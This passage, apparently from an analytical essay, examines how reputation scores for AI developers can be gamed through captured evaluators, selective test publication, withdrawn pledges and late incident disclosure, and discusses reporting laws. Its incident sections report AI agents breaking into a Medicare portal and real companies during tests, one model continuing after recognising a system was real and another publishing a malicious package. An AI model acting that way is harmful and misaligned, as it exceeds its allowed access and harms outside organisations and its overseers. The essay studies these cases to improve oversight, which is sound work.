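*AgentValve* uses maximum flow for a different purpose. Anduin helps a buyer choose a provider, while AgentValve decides whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused trust to cover it, and the system reserves that trust until the buyer reports the result:

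- After good feedback, the system releases the reserved trust and adds the value of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, it releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- After bad feedback, it permanently deletes the reserved trust along the whole route.

At any moment, honest agents can't have more money at risk with dishonest ones than the total trust they have extended to them. If two honest agents each trust a swindler with $10, they can't have more than $20 at risk, even if the swindler creates thousands of accounts that trust one another with $1,000 each. In a test with 10,000 fake (Sybil) identities, the amount at risk stayed at its cap, whereas two policies based on global ratings would have authorised 10,000 times as much. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works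 as intended.

A malicious buyer could also pay honest sellers and leave bad feedback to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of a route. With a cap of six links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust between them.

Limiting payments to short routes also blocks many legitimate ones. The designers built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. Routes of at most two links allowed 13 of them, and routes of up to ten links allowed 50. Another 44 were impossible with routes of any length because the network had too little trust between the parties. In a much denser artificial network, nearly every payment went through, so the system might suit a mature market better than today's.

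AgentValve is also expensive for small purchases. Approving the simplest kind of payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, several times the price of a typical x402 purchase. AgentValve makes more sense for a $1,000 order, where the possible loss justifies the fee.

The cap limits losses at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. If customers don't recognise a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the swindler can use it again. A seller can also raise its cap by behaving well. If honest buyers give good feedback on $1,000 of purchases, they extend $1,000 of new trust, which the seller can later exploit. Newcomers have to pay for their first trust dollar for dollar, so a newcomer that pays a $20 fee and steals $20 has gained nothing.

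Like Anduin, AgentValve depends on its starting point, a set of "TrustRoots". These are agents presumed honest that supply the first trust in the network. Whoever sets up the system chooses them, and a dishonest choice would void the guarantee. Binding agents to accountable owners would make that choice easier to check.

### When raters are few and named

A reputation system for AI developers might have fewer than ten serious raters, such as testing organisations, auditors and government institutes, and none of them is likely to be a Sybil identity. The danger is that a developer influences a genuine rater through fees, access to models or the prospect of future work. METR acknowledged pressure of this kind in its report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

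An agreement filter would do harm here. Suppose five evaluators each run 100 trials on a model, and four find no failures while the fifth finds 20. The pooled score is 0.96, well outside the fifth evaluator's range, so Whitby and colleagues' filter would remove that evaluator and report a score of 0.998. But the fifth evaluator may have used a better attack. When raters are experts and failures are hard to find, the scorer should investigate a dissenting report before deciding how much weight to give it.

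Discounting raters by their past accuracy carries over better. A scorer can track how models turn out after each evaluator approves them, and keep separate records for approvals and warnings, as TRAVOS does with its bands. But an evaluator that assesses five models a year will take years to build a useful record, and a serious fault in an approved model may never come to light.

The scorer therefore has to allow for conflicts of interest before it has much of a record to go on. Suppose, as in the earlier certification example, that half of new models are sound and that an independent evaluator passes 90% of the sound models and 20% of the rest. A captured evaluator passes every model. The table shows what a reader should conclude if the evaluator has a 30% chance of being captured.

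| Evidence | Chance that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| A pass from an evaluator that is certainly independent | 82% |
| A pass from an evaluator that may be captured | 68% |
| Passes from five evaluators, each with a separate chance of capture | 98% |
| Passes from five evaluators that are either all captured or all independent | 70% |
| A fail from an evaluator that is certainly independent | 11% |
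| A fail from an evaluator that may be captured | 11% |

A scorer should discount favourable reports from an evaluator that the developer pays but give its unfavourable reports full weight, because an evaluator captured by the developer never fails its model. If the evaluator has ties to a competitor, the scorer should discount its criticism instead. The ordinary discounting rules can't do this, since they reduce the weight of a rater's good and bad reports by the same proportion.

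The number of evaluators also matters much less than their independence. Five passing evaluations from organisations that depend on the same developer are barely better than one. This is the closest equivalent of a Sybil attack among named raters, even though each organisation is real and may believe it is acting independently. A scorer can group evaluators by funder and limit each group's total weight, much as MiniRep does for agents that share a model.

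Removing an evaluator's financial incentive to be dishonest is better than adjusting for it. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, the evaluator expects the work to last another four years, and a damaging report has a 50% chance of ending it. Honesty then costs the evaluator $1 million on average. Suppose also that approving a faulty model would cost it $5 million in lost reputation if anyone found out, but the chance of that is only 10%. A dishonest approval then costs $500,000 on average, so the evaluator does better by approving the model.

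If a common fund paid evaluators and assigned them to developers, evaluators would no longer risk their income by reporting honestly. The people running the fund would then need protection from influence, especially if developers supplied the money.

The flow-based systems offer two further ideas. Anduin's ratings differ from buyer to buyer, and a reader of safety scores could likewise choose which evaluators to count instead of accepting one official total. An insurer might leave out every evaluator that takes money from developers, while a customer with less at stake might include them but give them less weight. The scorer would then have to publish each evaluator's verdicts and financial ties separately. AgentValve's cap suggests that a customer unsure of the evaluators should limit what it entrusts to a model, for example by keeping it away from payments until there is more evidence.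 That limit doesn't protect outsiders, though, who may bear most of the harm if a dangerous model passes.

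## How developers can shape the evidence about themselves

Honest and independent raters can still produce a misleading score if they see only some of the outcomes. Suppose a developer has 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, and all the good ones but only five of the bad ones become public. Every entry in the public record is true, but the record shows 80 successes in 85 cases (94%), which gives a beta score of 81/87, or 0.93. The score would be 0.79 if all 100 outcomes were public.

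### Correcting for unreported failures

Let k be the chance that a failure becomes public divided by the chance that a success does. In the example k is 0.25. If v is the success rate in the visible record, the true rate p follows from:

p/(1 − p) = k × v/(1 − v)

The visible odds of success are 80 to 5, or 16 to 1. A quarter of that is 4 to 1, or a success rate of 80%. A scorer can get the same answer by dividing the number of reported failures by k. But k is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

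| Assumed k | Estimated failures | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 44% |

Even if k were known exactly, the corrected rate would have a wide margin of error. The five reported failures could easily have been three or seven by chance, which would make the corrected rate 87% or 74%. A scorer who treats all 20 estimated failures as observed will understate this margin by nearly half.

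If only a fraction k of failures become public, a scorer can estimate the true number by dividing the reported failures by k. When no failures are reported, this estimate is zero whatever the value of k. The scorer can instead raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 3/(kn), where n is the number of trials. After 1,000 trials with no reported failures, the bound is 0.3% if every failure would have become public and 3% if only one in ten would.

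### Claims that are hard to fail

A developer also influences its record by choosing what to promise. Suppose it would keep 19 of 20 easy pledges and 5 of 10 hard ones. If it makes only the easy pledges, it scores 20/22, or 0.91. If it makes all 30 pledges, it scores 25/32, or 0.78, although it behaves no worse.

Vague pledges are even safer for the developer because nobody can show that it broke them. A narrow scope can also protect the developer. The seven companies that signed the White House pledges in July 2023 applied them to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, when eight more companies signed that September, the scope changed to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under either wording, nobody could show that a company had broken the pledges if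 it released only weaker models.

The same study recommends that each pledge state its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months. A scorer could also write a standard list of claims for every developer to accept or decline. Declined claims would not affect the score, but the score would appear with the number of claims accepted, so readers could compare 0.91 on 20 of 30 claims with a rival's 0.78 on all 30.

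### Withdrawing a pledge before its test

Suppose a developer has made 20 pledges and is on course to break six of them. If it withdraws none, it scores 15/22, or 0.68. If it withdraws three of the six in time, the record shows 14 kept and three broken, and it scores 0.79. If it withdraws all six, it scores 0.94. Withdrawing these pledges has the same effect on the score as leaving the failures unreported.

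Anthropic's pause commitment is the best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that three other developers had also retreated from such commitments.

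Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, and a RAND report that Anthropic cites describes the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly on safety and turned their attention to competitiveness. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

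The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also note that Anthropic acknowledged a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a pause.

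Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer an open withdrawal to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. These positions are more compatible than they look, because withdrawing a pledge openly is more honest than breaking it quietly, but a pledge that a developer can withdraw is still poor evidence of what the developer will do under pressure.

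If a scorer dropped withdrawn pledges, developers could erase failures they foresaw. Counting every withdrawal as a broken pledge would treat a company that gives notice no better than one that doesn't, and would discourage companies from making pledges. A scorer could instead keep checking developers against the original wording. If Anthropic never goes past an old threshold without the promised safeguards, the withdrawal doesn't lower its score. If it does, the scorer records a departure from the 2023 pledge, along with the date the company gave notice.

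Scorers can check a pledge only if it was clear to begin with. Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for its higher safety levels, so nobody can check whether it met them. It also made one threshold much higher, raising it from a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher to a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. A scorer who used only the current policy would miss the change.

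Version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to cyber operations. A scorer who took the list of risks from that version would have had no category for cyberattacks that April, when Anthropic's models began breaking into real companies during tests.

Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. It grades its own progress on these goals, but outsiders can also grade it if each goal has a date and an observable result.

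### Publishing the best of many tests

A developer that runs several tests can publish only the most flattering result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers did this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score. These developers tested many unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no unreleased variants from academic laboratories.

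Part of the benefit of picking the highest of several scores is luck. Each score has some random error, and the error in the highest one is probably favourable. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, the best of two identical variants scores 0.56σ too high on average, the best of ten 1.5σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That's correct, and it means the gap was noise, but a developer allowed to choose between the two scores would have published the higher one.

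How much luck adds in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the figure depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena is defending its product.

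Developers also benefit from choosing the variant that best suits the test, and new votes don't remove this part of the benefit. In the researchers' trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers this selection a service because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a service only if customers get that model and want what the voters wanted. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version.

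Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that lists a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same one. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. These rules address most of the effect of luck on scores, as well as the release of a different model from the one tested. But developers may still test several variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three variants at a time.

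Selective publication could distort safety tests more than rankings, because developers commission many of those tests themselves and new votes don't keep correcting the results, as they do for rankings. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests and its developer runs ten separate tests of 100 requests each, there is a 72% chance that at least one test finds two or fewer harmful answers. If the developer published only that test, the rate of harmful answers would appear to be 2% or less, while all ten tests together would give about 5%. Even complete results are only a guide to real use, since models may behave differently when tested.

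### Reporting an incident late

Delaying disclosure temporarily keeps a failure out of the record. In the clearest recent example, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

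The breach was therefore missing from OpenAI's own records for up to 54 days, and the company took at least another 29 days to tell the victim. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people even with partial information, and he agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company also promised immediate notice in future.

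In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That may well be true, but the finding came from the company being rated, and no one else had investigated the incident at the time.

A scorer should record delays in detection and notification separately, because slow detection counts against a developer's monitoring and slow notification counts against its openness.

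If the scorer uses a forgetting factor, a developer can also reduce a failure's effect on its current score by delaying the report, even if the scorer corrects the earlier scores. If old evidence loses 10% of its weight each month, a failure reported three months late enters the current score at 73% of its full weight, and one reported a year late at 28%. To prevent this, the scorer can correct the earlier scores but start discounting the failure only when it becomes public.

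### What silence should count for

Companies can also leave a scorer's questions unanswered. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond to its survey, according to NDTV. They ranked lowest. The ranking can't show whether weaker companies are less willing to answer or whether not answering lowers a company's grade. Mistral said that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

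In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. Suppose every developer has a safety test result between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. A developer can publish the result or withhold it, but can't falsify it. If nobody published, customers would expect a result of 50 from each developer, so those with more than 50 would publish. Customers would then expect an average of 25 from the rest, so those with more than 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. This unravelling argument suggests that competition alone can force developers to disclose their results.

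The unravelling argument assumes that publishing a result doesn't harm the developer and that customers know the result exists. If publishing does as much harm as losing five points, for instance because it helps attackers, developers with results below 10 will stay silent. Companies that don't disclose how they protect their model weights may have a similar reason. Giving them zero, as the study of White House commitments did, applies the argument where its first assumption may not hold.

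Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose. Let h be the chance that a developer has a result at all. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad result, or it may have none. With results spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers publish only those above:

x = 100 × √(1 − h)/(1 + √(1 − h))

The cut-off is 41 if h is 0.5, 24 if h is 0.9 and 9 if h is 0.99. Customers assign the cut-off value to every silent developer because it is the true average for that group, although it is wrong for nearly every developer in it. At an h of 0.9, a developer hiding a result of 0 is rated 24, and so is an untested developer whose product would score 50 on average.

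The two arguments apply to different kinds of evidence. A company knows whether it has a policy on reporting incidents, so a scorer can fairly count an unanswered survey question about the policy against it. But silence about incidents usually means that none occurred, that nobody looked, or that the company is hiding one. For incidents, the most useful thing a scorer can do is find out whether the evidence exists.

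### When looking for faults lowers the score

A reputation score rewards concealment if it treats a lack of disclosed incidents too favourably, and it punishes openness if it counts disclosed incidents regardless of how they came to light. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 illustrates the second problem. After OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six runs in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

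In the tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
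- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the review, outsiders might never have learned of the incidents, and they would have been missing from the company's record.

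Publicity focused on the breaches. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, is accurate, and the article notes that Anthropic was the second major laboratory to make such an admission that month. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, filed the case as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026). A score based on counting such entries would favour a developer that never checked its logs. If two developers each run 100 test campaigns and each has three breaches, the one that finds and reports them scores 98/102, or 0.96, while the one that doesn't look scores 0.99.

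The incentive to hide an incident is strong when outsiders rarely find out. Let w be the damage an incident does to a developer's reputation, d the chance that it comes out anyway, and h the extra penalty for having hidden it. Disclosure costs w, and hiding costs d × (w + h) on average. Disclosure is cheaper only if:

h > w × (1 − d)/d

If one hidden incident in ten comes out, concealment has to cost nine times as much as the incident itself.

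### Scoring disclosure separately

A scorer can keep a safety record and a disclosure record for each developer. An incident counts in the safety record no matter who found it. In the disclosure record, the developer gets a good mark for each known incident it reported promptly after finding it, and a bad mark for every other known incident. This rule gives sensible results in the cases above.

| Developer | Safety record | Disclosure record |
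|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three incidents | Three good outcomes: it notified the victims three days after identifying the incidents |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | One incident | One bad outcome: it took at least 29 days |
| A developer that never checks its logs | None | None |

The scorer shouldn't add or average the safety and disclosure scores. Suppose one developer has ten breaches in 100 campaigns and reports them all promptly, while another has 100 clean campaigns and therefore nothing to disclose. The first scores 0.89 for safety and 0.92 for disclosure, and the second scores 0.99 and 0.50. The developer with ten breaches would have a much higher average, 0.90 compared with 0.75.

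The disclosure record is better used to estimate k, the share of its incidents that a developer discloses. Suppose the estimate is 90% for the developer that reported three breaches in 100 campaigns and 10% for a rival that reported none. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 8% for the first developer and 29% for the second, so a cautious customer would choose the first.

A developer could try to exploit the rule by promptly reporting trivial incidents. If it reported 20 of these but hid one grave incident for months, its disclosure score would still be 21/23, or 0.91. The scorer therefore needs a separate disclosure record for serious incidents. The rule also doesn't penalize developers for failing to look for incidents, so the scorer should publish how much of its own activity each developer has searched.

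A scorer that credits a developer for disclosing incidents shouldn't automatically accept its explanation of them. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and it asserts that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked them. The false instructions support the first claim, but Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising a real system, which counts against that claim. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, including access to all the transcripts. Until an independent reviewer has examined the transcripts, a scorer can record the incidents but should leave their causes open.

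### Registers and random audits

If developers had to register each test before running it, outsiders would know that a result existed, and the unravelling argument would apply again. Each entry would list the claim, the method, the pass mark and the due date. Suppose a developer registers 12 tests and publishes nine passes. Leaving out the three missing results gives a score of 10/11, or 0.91. Counting them as failures gives 10/14, or 0.71, which the developer can correct by publishing the missing results.

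The weak point of registration is that a developer can run a test privately and register it only after seeing that the model passes. Outside testers can prevent this by keeping their questions secret and registering every test they are commissioned to run. Developers can still do it with tests they run in-house.

Random audits can estimate the reporting rate directly. Suppose a developer has reported 20 incidents, and auditors searching a random part of its records find ten, of which four are among the 20. The estimated reporting rate is 40%, which implies about 50 incidents in total. With a sample of only ten, though, the estimate is imprecise. Under a uniform prior, the rate has a 95% chance of lying between 17% and 69%, which corresponds to a total of between 29 and 119 incidents. The estimated rate will also be too high if auditors and developers both tend to find the obvious incidents.

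Rare incidents are hard to catch by sampling. Auditors who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. They would do better to run an automated search over all the runs and use random samples only to check the search. Such a search takes far more computing power than most auditors have. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Auditors would therefore probably have to use the developer's own machines and make sure the developer couldn't tamper with the results.

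### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside a company could see incidents as they happen, which would shorten both delays in the Medicare case. They would need access to raw logs, freedom to choose what to examine and the right to publish without the company's approval. If the company could block publication, the evaluators' silence, like the company's own, could mean either that there were no incidents or that the company was withholding them.

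Anthropic's new policy promises to show expert reviewers its reports with little or no redaction. But Williams and Freund note that review becomes compulsory only in narrow conditions, such as when a report on an extremely capable model has significant redactions. Anthropic defends this by saying that no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

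Employees already know things that an evaluator would have to discover. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden incident and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. By the formula for hiding an incident, the penalty for concealment then has to be only about 0.6 times the penalty for the incident to deter it, instead of nine times. Colleagues watch each other and fear the same employer, so their decisions aren't independent and the true chance of a report is probably lower. Legal protection for employees who report raises that chance by reducing what they risk.

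### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
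| Public access to the reports | None | None |
| Anonymised annual summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets the Californian deadlines and keeps the reports secret. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, and that the act forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. That ban matters for reputation scores because it covers what developers publish as well as what they file. Half-truths could be illegal if they mislead, but the ban doesn't require a company to disclose every failed test.

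New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Earlier drafts would have required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final version does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's reports will be as confidential as California's, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

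The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's code of practice also asks for safety and security reports, and Williams and Freund think these cover broadly similar material to the risk reports Anthropic now publishes. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told an inquiry that it would welcome this.

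The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that in California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been physically harmed in the Medicare breach or in Anthropic's three breaches, so none of them would qualify under that heading. They don't obviously fit the act's other headings either, which include harm from a catastrophic risk. A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't push developers to look for incidents.

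Even when a developer reports an incident, a scorer learns little. California can pass the reports to legislators and the governor, but these copies may omit what companies claim as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The annual summary is anonymous, so nobody can add its incidents to a particular developer's record. It could still help to estimate k for the whole industry. If a summary counted 40 incidents and only ten of them were public, the reporting rate would be 25%. A scorer could then divide every developer's reported failures by 0.25, but this would overcount failures for developers that report everything and leave those that report nothing with a count of zero.
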